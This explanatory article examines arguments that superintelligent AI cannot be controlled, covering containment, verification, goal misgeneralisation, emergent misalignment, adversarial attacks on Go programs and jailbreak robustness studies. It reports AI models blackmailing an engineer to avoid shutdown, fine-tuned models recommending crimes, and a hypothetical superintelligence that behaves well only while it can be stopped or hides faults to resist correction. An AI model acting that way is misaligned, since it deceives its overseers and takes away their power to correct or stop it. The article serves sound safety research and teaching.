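# Brittleness, uncontainability and unverifiability as arguments against controlling superintelligent AI

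## What does controlling a superintelligent AI mean, and what do the three arguments claim?

Brittleness, uncontainability and unverifiability are three arguments that humans could not control an artificial intelligence (AI) far more capable than themselves. The brittleness argument is that an AI that behaves safely in familiar situations may not do so in new ones. The uncontainability argument is that no barrier would contain such a system if people also wanted to use it. The unverifiability argument is that nobody could establish beforehand what it will do. *On Controllability of AI* (2020), a preprint by Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, includes all three in a longer list of limits on AI. The terms "brittleness" and "unverifiability" were already in use. The ideas are also older than the preprint, and other people have put forward versions of all three.

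### Superintelligence, control and alignment

A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field of thought. This definition follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* supplied much of the debate's vocabulary. Bostrom concedes that one version of the definition is vague, as Wilks (2019), a critic of the book, points out. The definition has to cover many fields because computers have long beaten people at narrow tasks such as arithmetic and chess. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky adds that the system need only perform perfectly at tasks that leave no room for improvement. For example, a superintelligence need not beat a careful opponent at tic-tac-toe, because even perfect play can only produce a draw.

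Control is the ability of humans to direct, limit, correct and stop an AI, whatever it would otherwise do. People do not control a system that happens to do what they want if they could not have stopped it from doing something else. In *Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) define control more abstractly. One system controls a second if the first can influence the second so as to reach the states of the world that the first desires. They add that such control is not enough for safety, since people often make unsafe choices.

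An AI is aligned if its goals match what its designers or users intend. It can be aligned without being under human control, just as a baby with good parents is not in charge of them, though they are far more capable and want what is good for it. A hostile AI that could not escape its confinement would be under control without being aligned.

Gordon Worley has tried to define alignment precisely. In this definition, h(x) is the value a human places on an option x, and a(x) is the value the AI places on it. The AI is aligned with the human over a set of options if, for every x and y in the set, h(x) ≤ h(y) implies a(x) ≤ a(y). In other words, whenever the human thinks y is at least as good as x, so does the AI. The definition is weak in one way, because an AI that values all options equally satisfies it, and strict in another, because the AI must be indifferent between two options whenever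 the human is. It doesn't address control, which concerns whether anyone could stop the AI.

### The car told to stop

Yampolskiy's *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the journal version of the preprint, distinguishes four kinds of control using the example of a self-driving car whose passenger says "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops immediately, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the shoulder. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger is probably looking for a restroom and stops at the first rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order and stops at the gym because the passenger would benefit from a workout.

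With each case, the machine's judgement replaces more of the passenger's. Under aligned control, whether the passenger can stop the car already depends on the AI's guess about why they want to stop. If it guesses wrong, a passenger who smelled burning brakes might be driven to a rest stop ten minutes away. Under delegated control, Yampolskiy says, the AI is in control.

Yampolskiy argues that none of the four gives people both safety and control with complete certainty. Literal obedience is dangerous, delegation surrenders control, and the two kinds in between trade off safety against control. There is also a short proof against explicit control, modelled on the liar paradox. If someone orders the AI to disobey, it violates the order whether it obeys or disobeys. The reasoning is sound but shows very little, because no human servant could carry out that order either, and nobody's safety depends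 on it. Brcic and Yampolskiy, who grade a long list of such results, record this one as holding "under degenerate conditions". The trade-off is the more serious claim, but it depends heavily on the words "complete certainty", since a car that pulls over on the shoulder seems both fairly safe and fairly obedient.

### Two ways to keep control

Bostrom divides the methods for controlling a superintelligence into capability control, which limits what the system can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals.

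*Superintelligence 13*, a reading group's notes on the book, lists the main forms of capability control. Boxing limits contact between the AI and the outside world. Incentive methods arrange the AI's surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. Stunting restricts its abilities or its information. Tripwires are hidden tests that trigger a shutdown if the AI goes past a set limit. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2014), the philosopher John Danaher discusses four forms of motivation selection. Developers could write the right goals or rules into the system directly, give it modest goals of narrow scope, specify a procedure by which it works out good goals for itself, or start from a mind whose motives are already acceptable and make it more intelligent.

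Either family has to be in place before the system becomes superintelligent because afterwards, in Bostrom's view as IEET reports it, people may be unable to constrain it at all. Yampolskiy calls capability control a temporary measure at best and says researchers generally agree. One reason, given in the reading group's notes, is that boxing or stunting a system stalls it without making its full capacity safe to use, and meanwhile someone less careful may build an unconstrained one. According to the same notes, this may be too pessimistic, since a constrained system might help people reach a more stable position.

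Together, the three arguments cover both families. Uncontainability is a direct objection to boxing. Brittleness applies mainly to motivation selection, because goals that looked right during development may lead to bad behavior in other situations. Unverifiability applies to both families, because an overseer (the person, team or program that checks an AI and can stop it) needs some way of knowing that the box is secure or the goals are right.

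### Specification, verification and distribution shift

A specification is an exact statement of what a system must do or must never do. For a tic-tac-toe program, it might be that the program never marks an occupied square and never loses. Verification means establishing, by proof or evidence, that a system meets its specification. This is easy for tic-tac-toe because players can fill the nine squares in at most 9! = 362,880 orders, and a computer can check them all. Yampolskiy accepts such a fixed program as fully controllable and safe. By contrast, "never harm a human being" is not yet a specification, because nobody has said exactly which events count as harm.

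A verifier is sound if it never approves an unsafe system, and complete if it approves every safe one. Either property is trivial to get alone. A verifier that rejects every tic-tac-toe program is sound and one that approves every program is complete, but both are useless. A more sensible verifier might reject any program of a hundred lines or more, play out every possible game with the rest, and approve those that never lose. It is sound but incomplete, because it also rejects longer programs that never lose. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, whom Yampolskiy quotes, expect many of the questions that arise in verifying AI-based systems to be undecidable, meaning that no single program can answer them correctly for every input. They conclude that engineers must settle for methods that are incomplete or unsound. The difference matters for safety because an incomplete verifier rejects some safe designs,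 while an unsound one may approve a dangerous design.

Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in which developers trained or tested a system and those in which it is used. For example, a self-driving car might be trained on dry roads and then used on snow. Its software is the same, but its past record is now a poor guide to what it will do.

### Where the names come from

In the 2022 article, the three names are among fifteen headings, which also include unpredictability, reward hacking and intractability. Most of the entries collect quotations with little argument between them. Yampolskiy means the entries to work together. In a 2021 Future of Life Institute interview, *Roman Yampolskiy on the Uncontrollability, Incomprehensibility, and Unexplainability of AI*, he called such limits a toolbox and said that people might dismiss any one of them, but that all of them together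 leave humans at the mercy of the systems.

The entry on brittleness opens with a passage from Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who founded a mathematical theory of learning. The passage is about systems programmed with explicit statements. Each statement may look reasonable to the programmer, but the system combines them in ways he or she did not plan, and the result doesn't match the reality it was meant to represent. A household robot with the rules "keep the floor clear" and "throw away broken things" might put a dropped pair of glasses in the bin. Valiant thought such failures were inevitable for any *programmed* system in a domain that has no good theory.

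On a strict reading, Valiant's remark does not apply to modern AI systems, which get most of their behaviour from training on data. The term "brittleness" has widened to include them because learned behaviour has a similar limitation. Training examples, like rules, cover only part of the world, and the system's behaviour elsewhere depends on how its learning happened to generalise. Miles Brundage makes this connection in a passage about what is called distribution shift, which Yampolskiy quotes under another heading. He argues that even a suitably trained neural network comes with no firm guarantee about future cases, since a morally relevant feature that made no difference in the earlier data could matter one day. In this wider sense, brittleness is the tendency of safe behaviour to fail when circumstances differ from those for which developers built or trained the system.

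The other two names have stayed closer to their original meanings. Containment means restricting an AI's effects on the world by isolating it or limiting its inputs and outputs. Uncontainability is the claim that no containment would hold a useful superintelligence. The entry cites the philosopher David Chalmers, who says a truly leakproof system "is impossible, or at least pointless". Unverifiability began as a broad thesis about the limits of checking mathematical proofs, software and intelligent agents. Applied to control, it is the claim that nobody can verify a superintelligence's safety to the required standard.

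### The three arguments in steps

Yampolskiy does not set the arguments out premise by premise. In a form that takes in the later, wider uses of the words, the argument from brittleness runs:

1. Developers can shape and check an AI's behaviour only over a limited range of situations.
2. A superintelligence will meet situations outside that range, some of them of its own making.
3. Safe behaviour inside the range does not ensure safe behaviour outside it.
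4. One serious failure by so capable a system could be beyond repair.
5. Therefore humans cannot rely on built-in or trained-in behaviour to keep a superintelligence safe.

Premise 3 is that failures outside the range are possible, with no estimate of how often they occur. If they were rare enough, or became rarer as systems improved, the argument would no longer support much of its conclusion.

The argument from uncontainability runs:

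1. A useful superintelligence must affect the world somehow, if only by giving people answers.
2. Any channel wide enough for useful output can also carry harmful influence, such as persuasion or faulty designs.
3. If its goals conflict with those of its overseers, the system has reason to exploit the channel, or any flaw in the barrier.
4. A system far more capable than its overseers will find means of doing so that they can neither foresee nor block.
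5. Therefore no containment will hold a superintelligence that is both useful and in conflict with its overseers.

Anyone can contain a computer that is switched off, which is why the argument needs the word "useful". Premise 3 also makes it conditional on a failure of alignment. Without that condition the system might have no reason to break out, but then the overseers would have to know that its goals were harmless, and that is the business of the last argument:

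1. To run a superintelligence safely, humans must first establish that it meets an adequate safety specification.
2. No general procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it meets such a specification.
3. A proof about one particular program holds only if the specification, the model of the world and everything else it assumes are correct.
4. Tests cover finitely many situations and cannot exclude failure in the others.
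5. The stakes call for more certainty than such proofs and tests can give.
6. Therefore humans cannot establish a superintelligence's safety to the standard required.

Premise 2 is a theorem related to Alan Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will ever halt. Premise 5 is a judgement about acceptable risk, which no theorem could establish.

### What "impossible" can mean

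In a 2008 essay, *On Doing the Impossible*, Yudkowsky distinguished two uses of the word "impossible." One refers to a mathematical proof of impossibility from stated axioms. The other means "I can't see any way to do that." People understand gears well enough to prove that no arrangement of them makes a perpetual motion machine. When people don't understand a field, they also find no solutions, but some years of work may change that. Yudkowsky admitted that he had always used the word in the second sense.

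Yampolskiy quotes the distinction and aims for proof. His later survey with Mario Brcic marks uncontainability and unverifiability as proven, but its table does not include brittleness. The 2022 article presents a proof of uncontainability by Alfonseca and colleagues, but acknowledges that it covers "only" arbitrary programs. The proof therefore does not rule out containing a particular system designed with containment in mind.

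People also draw conclusions of different strength from these arguments. The weakest is that nobody can perfectly guarantee safety. A stronger one is that nobody can make a superintelligence adequately safe, and the strongest is that humans would have no control over it at all. The lack of a perfect guarantee does not by itself settle whether something is safe enough. For example, people drive across bridges even though no engineer can prove that a bridge will never fall.

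The 2022 article contains all of these conclusions. Yampolskiy writes that the best humanity can hope for is "safer AI", not AI that is 100% safe. This rules out only a guarantee of safety. To conclude that safety would be inadequate, he adds the premise that partial safety does not exist where human survival is at stake, which other researchers dispute. Yet he allows that people could give up some capability in return for some control and end up with a very beneficial system that carries "only a limited degree of risk". That is hard to reconcile with the stronger conclusions, unless a system so restricted no longer counts as superintelligent.

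Yampolskiy claims that less intelligent agents cannot permanently control more intelligent ones. He relies partly on the absence of evidence that they can, and places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks the problem is solvable. This may be a good reason not to build a superintelligent system yet, but as an argument for impossibility it belongs to Yudkowsky's second kind.

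## Why can safe behaviour in training fail in new situations?

Engineers usually judge a learned system by its expected error, the probability that it gets a randomly drawn case wrong. This probability depends on the distribution the case is drawn from, meaning which kinds of case can occur and how likely each one is. The same system can therefore have very different expected errors in training and in use.

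Suppose a self-driving car mishandles half of the snow-covered junctions it reaches and makes no other mistakes. If 0.01% of the junctions it meets in training are snow-covered, it would be expected to mishandle 0.5 × 0.01% = 0.005% of them all, or one in 20,000. In a country where 5% of junctions are snow-covered, it would be expected to mishandle 0.5 × 5% = 2.5%, or one in 40, which is 500 times the rate in training.

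Testing on more cases like those in training would probably have missed this fault. At a failure rate of 0.005%, the chance of seeing no failure in 10,000 junctions is (1 − 0.00005)^10,000, or about 61%. Training also does little to correct the fault, because even a car that mishandled every snowy junction would have a training error of only 0.01%. Fixing it would barely lower the average error, and would not lower it at all if the training data contained no snow.

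### When training error limits error in use

Some guarantees are possible if the two distributions are similar enough. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved one for systems that sort cases into two classes, such as a spam filter trained on some people's email and then used on a new person's. Call the training distribution S (for source) and the distribution in use T (for target). Training picks a rule h from a set H of rules that the system could learn. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in H satisfies

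ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½D + 4√[(2v log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

- ε_T(h) is the expected error of h in use, and ε_S(h) is its expected error in training.
- D measures how far apart the distributions are, as far as the rules in H are concerned. Any two rules disagree on some share of the cases from S and some share of the cases from T. D is twice the largest gap between those shares for any pair of rules, estimated from m unlabelled cases from each distribution.
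- The square-root term allows for bad luck in the samples. In it, v is the VC dimension of H, the largest number of cases that the rules in H can label in every possible way. More flexible systems have a higher v.
- λ is the lowest total error, adding S and T together, that any single rule in H achieves.

The proof compares h with h*, the rule that achieves λ. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement in use exceeds their disagreement in training by at most ½D, apart from sampling error. In training, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these facts gives the bound.

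For the car, if each junction is a yes-or-no decision and the other junctions keep their relative frequencies, the rate at which any two rules disagree can change by at most 5% − 0.01% = 4.99%. If some rule in H handles every junction correctly, λ is zero, and with unlimited samples the bound is 0.005% + 4.99%, or just under 5%. The true error is 2.5%, so the bound is correct and fairly informative.

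The bound is rarely this useful for real systems. With a VC dimension of only 1,000, a million cases from each distribution and δ at 5%, the square-root term alone is about 0.68, and large neural networks have far higher VC dimensions. Someone also has to collect cases from T beforehand, and estimating λ requires correct answers for them. A large bound doesn't prove that a learned system is brittle, because its actual error may still be small.

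### Many rules fit the same data

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new cases from the training distribution. The model it returns may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training.

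Researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier that differed only in their random seeds. The copies performed almost identically on ordinary test images, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The lower average may just mean that pixelated images are hard, but the wider spread means that some copies had learned rules that carried over better than others. Their scores on ordinary images gave little indication of which copies these were. The researchers found the same pattern in ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in diabetics when they tested the copies on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

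Sometimes learning the wrong rule improves a model's performance on the training data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they suspected were cancerous. Using the ink improves accuracy on photographs like those, so training on more of them would not fix the problem.

Training data can also leave a model's values underspecified. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small language model on documents that explained the same tastes in cheese, using affordability for one copy and American culture for the other. They then fine-tuned both copies, which means training them further on a smaller, specialised dataset. Both received the same chats expressing those tastes, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards, the affordability copy favoured cheaper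 options in art and transport, while the American copy took more pro-American positions in politics. The chats were consistent with either value, so the difference came from the earlier documents.

### Skill can carry over without the goal

A system in a new situation may become incompetent, like a robot that walks into a wall. It may instead stay competent but pursue a goal its designers did not intend, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can.

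Their best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and must pass enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right and getting the coin had earned identical rewards in training, and the agent had learned to go right, which was apparently easier.

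The researchers described the agent's rule as "go right", but another rule, such as heading for the wall, might fit the same behaviour. To check, they made the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right.

The researchers also offer a formal test, which counts a failure as goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little reward and its path is more probable for an agent pursuing some goal than for one following an unoptimised policy. On a small grid, the test put the probability of goal-directedness above 99.9% for an agent that walked efficiently to the goal's old position, and at about 7% for one that got stuck. The researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments.

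In another of their games, the agent earned rewards by opening chests, which needed keys. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys outnumbered chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. The unintended goal of collecting keys had been a means to the intended goal of opening chests, and it persisted after it stopped being useful.

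These were small networks playing toy games, and the designers had built in the ambiguity and could also remove it. When coins were placed randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents learned to handle coins placed anywhere when training scattered them over only the rightmost 20% of each level. In both cases, though, the designers knew which feature to vary.

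### Emergent misalignment

Training a language model on a narrow subject can change its behaviour far outside that subject. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code written in answer to programming requests. The model then began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports that Betley's team found misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance. Fine-tuning on secure code had no such effect. Most of the effect also disappeared when Betley's team presented the same insecure code as material for a security course, which suggests that the apparent intent behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

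Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI got the same result in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Models trained on correct advice showed no broad misalignment. The effect also appeared when the team used reinforcement learning to reward wrong answers, even though this method gives the model only a score and no bad examples to copy.

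How common the effect is depends on the model and the data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) compared models trained on insecure code with the same models trained on secure code. Asked to complete "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", a model trained on secure code wrote that it would end the friendship. The same model trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun and then shooting. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but of 12 models with openly available weights, only two, both very large, showed it in both of two training runs. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping the training early avoided it and kept at least 90% of what the training taught about coding.

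Training on bad advice makes open models misbehave more than training on insecure code does. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training on risky financial data raised Llama-3.3-70B's share of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and dangerous advice, on subjects outside the training data. Their score is the rise in misbehaviour as a share of the largest possible rise, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Averaged over the datasets, Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565 and Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.306. Ministral also lost some general ability, which may account for part of its score. The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B,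 scored 0.079 and 0.001, though the fine-tuning method may have had little effect on Qwen's unusual architecture. Control models trained on the same prompts with good answers scored close to zero.

Other results complicate the picture:

- In Nadaf's own runs on a 14-billion-parameter model, the security-course control failed. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and those trained on the educational version 4.5% to 8.0%.
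- *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in this field, fine-tuned models on harmless aesthetic and scatological preferences and still classed about 5% of coherent answers as misaligned. Rates that low are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything malicious, but harmless data cannot so easily explain a rate of 40%.
- *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) traces an apparently instant cure for the condition to differences in the length of the training answers.

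The leading explanation is that models learn types of character from their initial training text, and that later training on narrow bad examples strengthens a bad one. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that corresponds to a "toxic persona". Adding it made the normal model misaligned, and subtracting it made misaligned models behave better. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, traced similar features in open models to web pages about villains and domination. Nadaf blocked a set of persona-related directions throughout fine-tuning and cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but the model then also failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. There may be more than one bad character. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), removing the direction found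 in an insecure-code model made a model trained on bad medical advice more misaligned, while removing the medical model's own direction made it less so.

A fault in one kind of training data can cause bad behaviour in areas where nobody is looking for it, which is why the insecure-code model matters to the brittleness argument. A developer who tested that model only on programming would not have learned that it recommended crimes. But developers seldom train on thousands of bad answers, and the controls trained on good answers suggest that ordinary narrow training is much safer.

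### Why a superintelligence would bring its own shift

A superintelligence would meet circumstances that nobody could arrange in advance, partly because it would have options that no training case contained. A chatbot without access to a bank account has had no chance to steal from one, so its record doesn't show what it would do with access. Developers can test this in today's systems with pretend accounts, but they cannot build such a test for an ability they do not understand, such as a method of persuasion that no human has thought of.

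A more capable system can also search through more options for the one it rates highest. If its learned ratings are badly wrong for a tiny fraction of them, it is disproportionately likely to choose an option it has overrated. Rare errors can therefore become common, as they did when the car moved to a snowy country.

Having power over its overseers would also be new to the system. Training happens while people can still correct it or switch it off, so the rules "behave well" and "behave well while people can stop you" fit the training data equally well. They lead to different behaviour only once people can no longer stop the system. Simulating that situation helps only if the system does not recognise the simulation as a test.

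The system would also change the distribution by acting. Spam filters already do this in a small way, because spammers rewrite their messages to get past them. A superintelligence that reorganised an economy or invented new technologies would do so on a vast scale. T is fixed in the theorem of Ben-David and colleagues, but here it depends on h, so nobody can collect cases from T before deploying h. If the system also rewrote itself, h would change too. Yampolskiy treats such a self-improving system as the worst case and argues that people will get only one chance to control it, though they may have several attempts at easier versions of the problem.

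All this makes a large shift very likely, but a large shift does not always cause failure. An honest person can win the lottery and stay honest. Greater skill does not settle whether a system will fail, since even superhuman Go programs have lost to opponents who steered them into unusual positions. Developers might extend a system's powers gradually and gather new cases at each stage, so that no single shift is large. That seems a good plan for most abilities, but it works less well for the ability to resist correction, because people may no longer be able to correct the system after the first real case. No experiment tests this directly, since nobody has built a superintelligence.

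### Broader training and general principles

A natural reply to the brittleness argument is that developers can train on more kinds of situation, teach principles instead of examples, and keep training the system while it is in use. There is good evidence that all three help in existing systems.

The AI company Anthropic found in 2025 that models from across the industry would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this behaviour in the company's Claude 4 models largely to gaps in their safety training. That training had consisted almost entirely of chats, which had been enough for models that only chatted but not for models that could use tools and act on their own. Adding descriptions of tools to the training chats produced a small but significant improvement, even though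 the tools were of no use in those chats.

Training on situations very like the test worked less well than one might expect. After Claude Sonnet 4 was trained on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined a similar opportunity to misbehave, its misbehaviour on three tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios of the same type, almost never blackmailed anyone. But it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training, so a developer could not have judged its safety from the blackmail score alone.

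The best dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, looked quite different from the tests. Training on it matched the best results from the test-like examples with about 1/28 as much text, and the resulting model also did better on a broader assessment. This is evidence that principles can carry over to new situations.

Li and colleagues found the same with open models. They trained the models on documents explaining the intended principles, then on ordinary conversations that followed those principles. In tests where an email agent discovers that its company may replace it, harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning, but without the documents, left the rates at 48% and 14%. The advantage of using the documents may not last, because training without them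 caught up on one of the models when it used far more conversations. Adding detailed sub-rules to a bare list of rules also reduced misbehaviour, although explanations did more to stop the models from twisting their own safety rules to justify harm.

The tests in these studies were new to the models, but they covered only situations that people had thought of. Kutasov and colleagues say that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in scenarios they did not test, and that aligning superintelligent models is still unsolved. Their results weaken any claim that safe behaviour never generalises, but do not show that it would generalise to powers that no test has included.

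Continuing to train a system while it is in use could narrow that gap. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that kept learning after the coin had moved and learned to pursue the right goal, though it received no reward information in the new levels. In language models, Wang and colleagues used about 200 good examples to reverse the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. But somebody first had to notice that the model was misaligned, and the model could not prevent its retraining. A superintelligence might hide the fault or resist correction, so continued training can preserve human control only while people still have enough control to retrain the system.

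## Does greater capability make safety less brittle?

A sufficiently capable system might need less correction. Many failures of brittle systems come from poor understanding. A household robot that understood more, for example, would not put dropped glasses in the bin. A more capable system has also usually learned from more situations, so fewer are new to it, and it may notice when something is strange and ask for help. On this view, brittleness is mostly incompetence, and a superintelligence would have very little of it.

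Critics have two main replies. The first is that a system can understand what people want without wanting it too, as a con artist does, so goal misgeneralisation could persist in a very capable system. The second is that greater capability makes failures rarer without removing them all, and someone can search for the rest. If a system mishandles one request in a billion, people making requests at random will hardly ever find it, but anyone who knows the request can use it repeatedly.

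Researchers therefore distinguish how well a system does on typical inputs (average-case performance) from how well it does on the inputs it handles worst (worst-case performance). Both sides could be right if greater capability improves average-case performance much faster than worst-case performance.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

The best evidence comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo learned by playing against itself and searches possible continuations before each move. With 4,096 search steps per move, it is much stronger than the best humans.

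The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, on games against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. During training and play, it could see how KataGo's network would respond to any position, but it had no access to the network's weights and could make only legal moves. It trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones.

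The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, by getting it to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against premature passing, and this adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games. But when they repeated the training, they got a new adversary that gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often the estimate drops only one move before the capture.

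The new adversary won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move. Even when KataGo searched ten million steps per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, the adversary won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs.

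One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. Playing without a computer's help, the expert won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and won even after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the same trick against several other leading Go programs. KataGo had been in wide public use since 2019, but as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited the weakness before.

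KataGo's goal throughout was to win, so its losses came from a hidden weakness rather than a wrong goal. They show that superhuman skill does not automatically remove elementary blunders. The result is also encouraging, because a weak player found a serious flaw in a much stronger one by practising against a frozen copy. Overseers could test a system the same way before releasing it, if they can recognise its failures.

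### How later defences fared

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the trick was under way. By May 2023, the old adversary won none of 50 games against a version using just 32 search steps. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of games against the same version using 4,096 steps.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

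- KataGo's developers kept adding examples of the trick to its training. A new adversary still won 56% of games against the May 2024 version at 65,536 steps.
- The researchers trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender nearly always beat the earlier attackers, but the last attacker won 42% of games against it at 65,536 steps. A separately trained attacker, which used less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096.
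- They built a Go program around a different type of neural network, in case the old type was to blame. It lost 78% of games to an adversary trained against it.

Defending against any fixed attack took little compute. The defences failed because the attackers could adapt, usually by varying the ring in a way that a human could have answered just as easily. Attacks still came to require more compute, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of them might protect a Go program fully, though nobody had done so in these experiments.

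### Language models: size, reasoning and safeguards

Language models have a much broader understanding than Go programs, so they might be better at spotting a trick. Most tests of this use jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules.

Making a model bigger can make it more resistant to attack, but not reliably. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on text classifiers with between 7.6 million and about 12 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. In judging film reviews, the smallest model was nearly always fooled, and the largest less than 20% of the time. In spotting spam, however, one fiftyfold increase in size made the attack more successful. Training on attacked examples was a far more dependable defense. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90%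 to below 20%. Larger models were better at applying this training to slightly different attacks, but no model reliably resisted a very different one.

Howe and colleagues also found that when attackers and defenders both double their computing power, attackers gain the advantage at every model size tested. This advantage shrank as models grew, so defenders might have the advantage with large enough models.

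*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) found that the safety benefit of a larger model depends on the attack. Going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters cut the success rate of a compute-intensive attack from 99% to 73%, but that of a less intensive one only from 99% to 94%. To succeed half the time against the larger model, attackers needed 20 times as much computing power for the first attack and nearly three times as much for the second. Safety training could also make a model more vulnerable to some attacks. In one small model, it reduced the success rate of one attack from 98% to 75% but raised that of another from 36% to 67%.

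*Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found that on tasks with clear rules, attacks on OpenAI's early reasoning models succeeded less often when the models thought for longer before answering. In many cases the success rate fell towards zero, without any training against those attacks. Attackers still found loopholes in requests where it was debatable whether an answer broke the rules, because extra reasoning helps a model apply a rule to an unusual case but does little to clarify a vague rule.

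A newer test, *CAVEAT* (2026), sends AI agents to an online shop that steers them towards bad purchases. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol missed the best purchase 48.3% of the time with low reasoning effort and 10.0% with high effort. For the older GPT-5.5, the rate fell from 88.3% to 51.7%. But according to *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), extra reasoning helps most when models are already robust, and Wu and Xiang (2025) found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that extra reasoning makes models less robust if attackers can read it.

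In comparisons between models, robustness is only loosely related to general ability. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), which analyses a large public competition to attack AI agents, found little or no consistent link between the two. *AgentPerturb* (2026) found that more capable models tend to cope better with disruptions, but of two DeepSeek models one point apart on a capability index, one lost more than ten times as much performance as the other. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), three recent Claude models had failure rates between 2.72% and 8.19%, and the newest model had the highest rate.

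Developers can also add safeguards to a finished model. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), reminding a model of its responsibilities cut the success rate of attacks from 50% to 10% on one small model and from 45% to 5% on another. The test used only 20 prompts per model and did not measure whether the reminder made the models refuse harmless requests.

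*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a more serious safeguard, a two-stage filter for Claude. Testers needed 30 hours to find the first serious weakness, and nobody found a single method that got answers to all eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The filter refused only 0.05% of queries in ordinary use.

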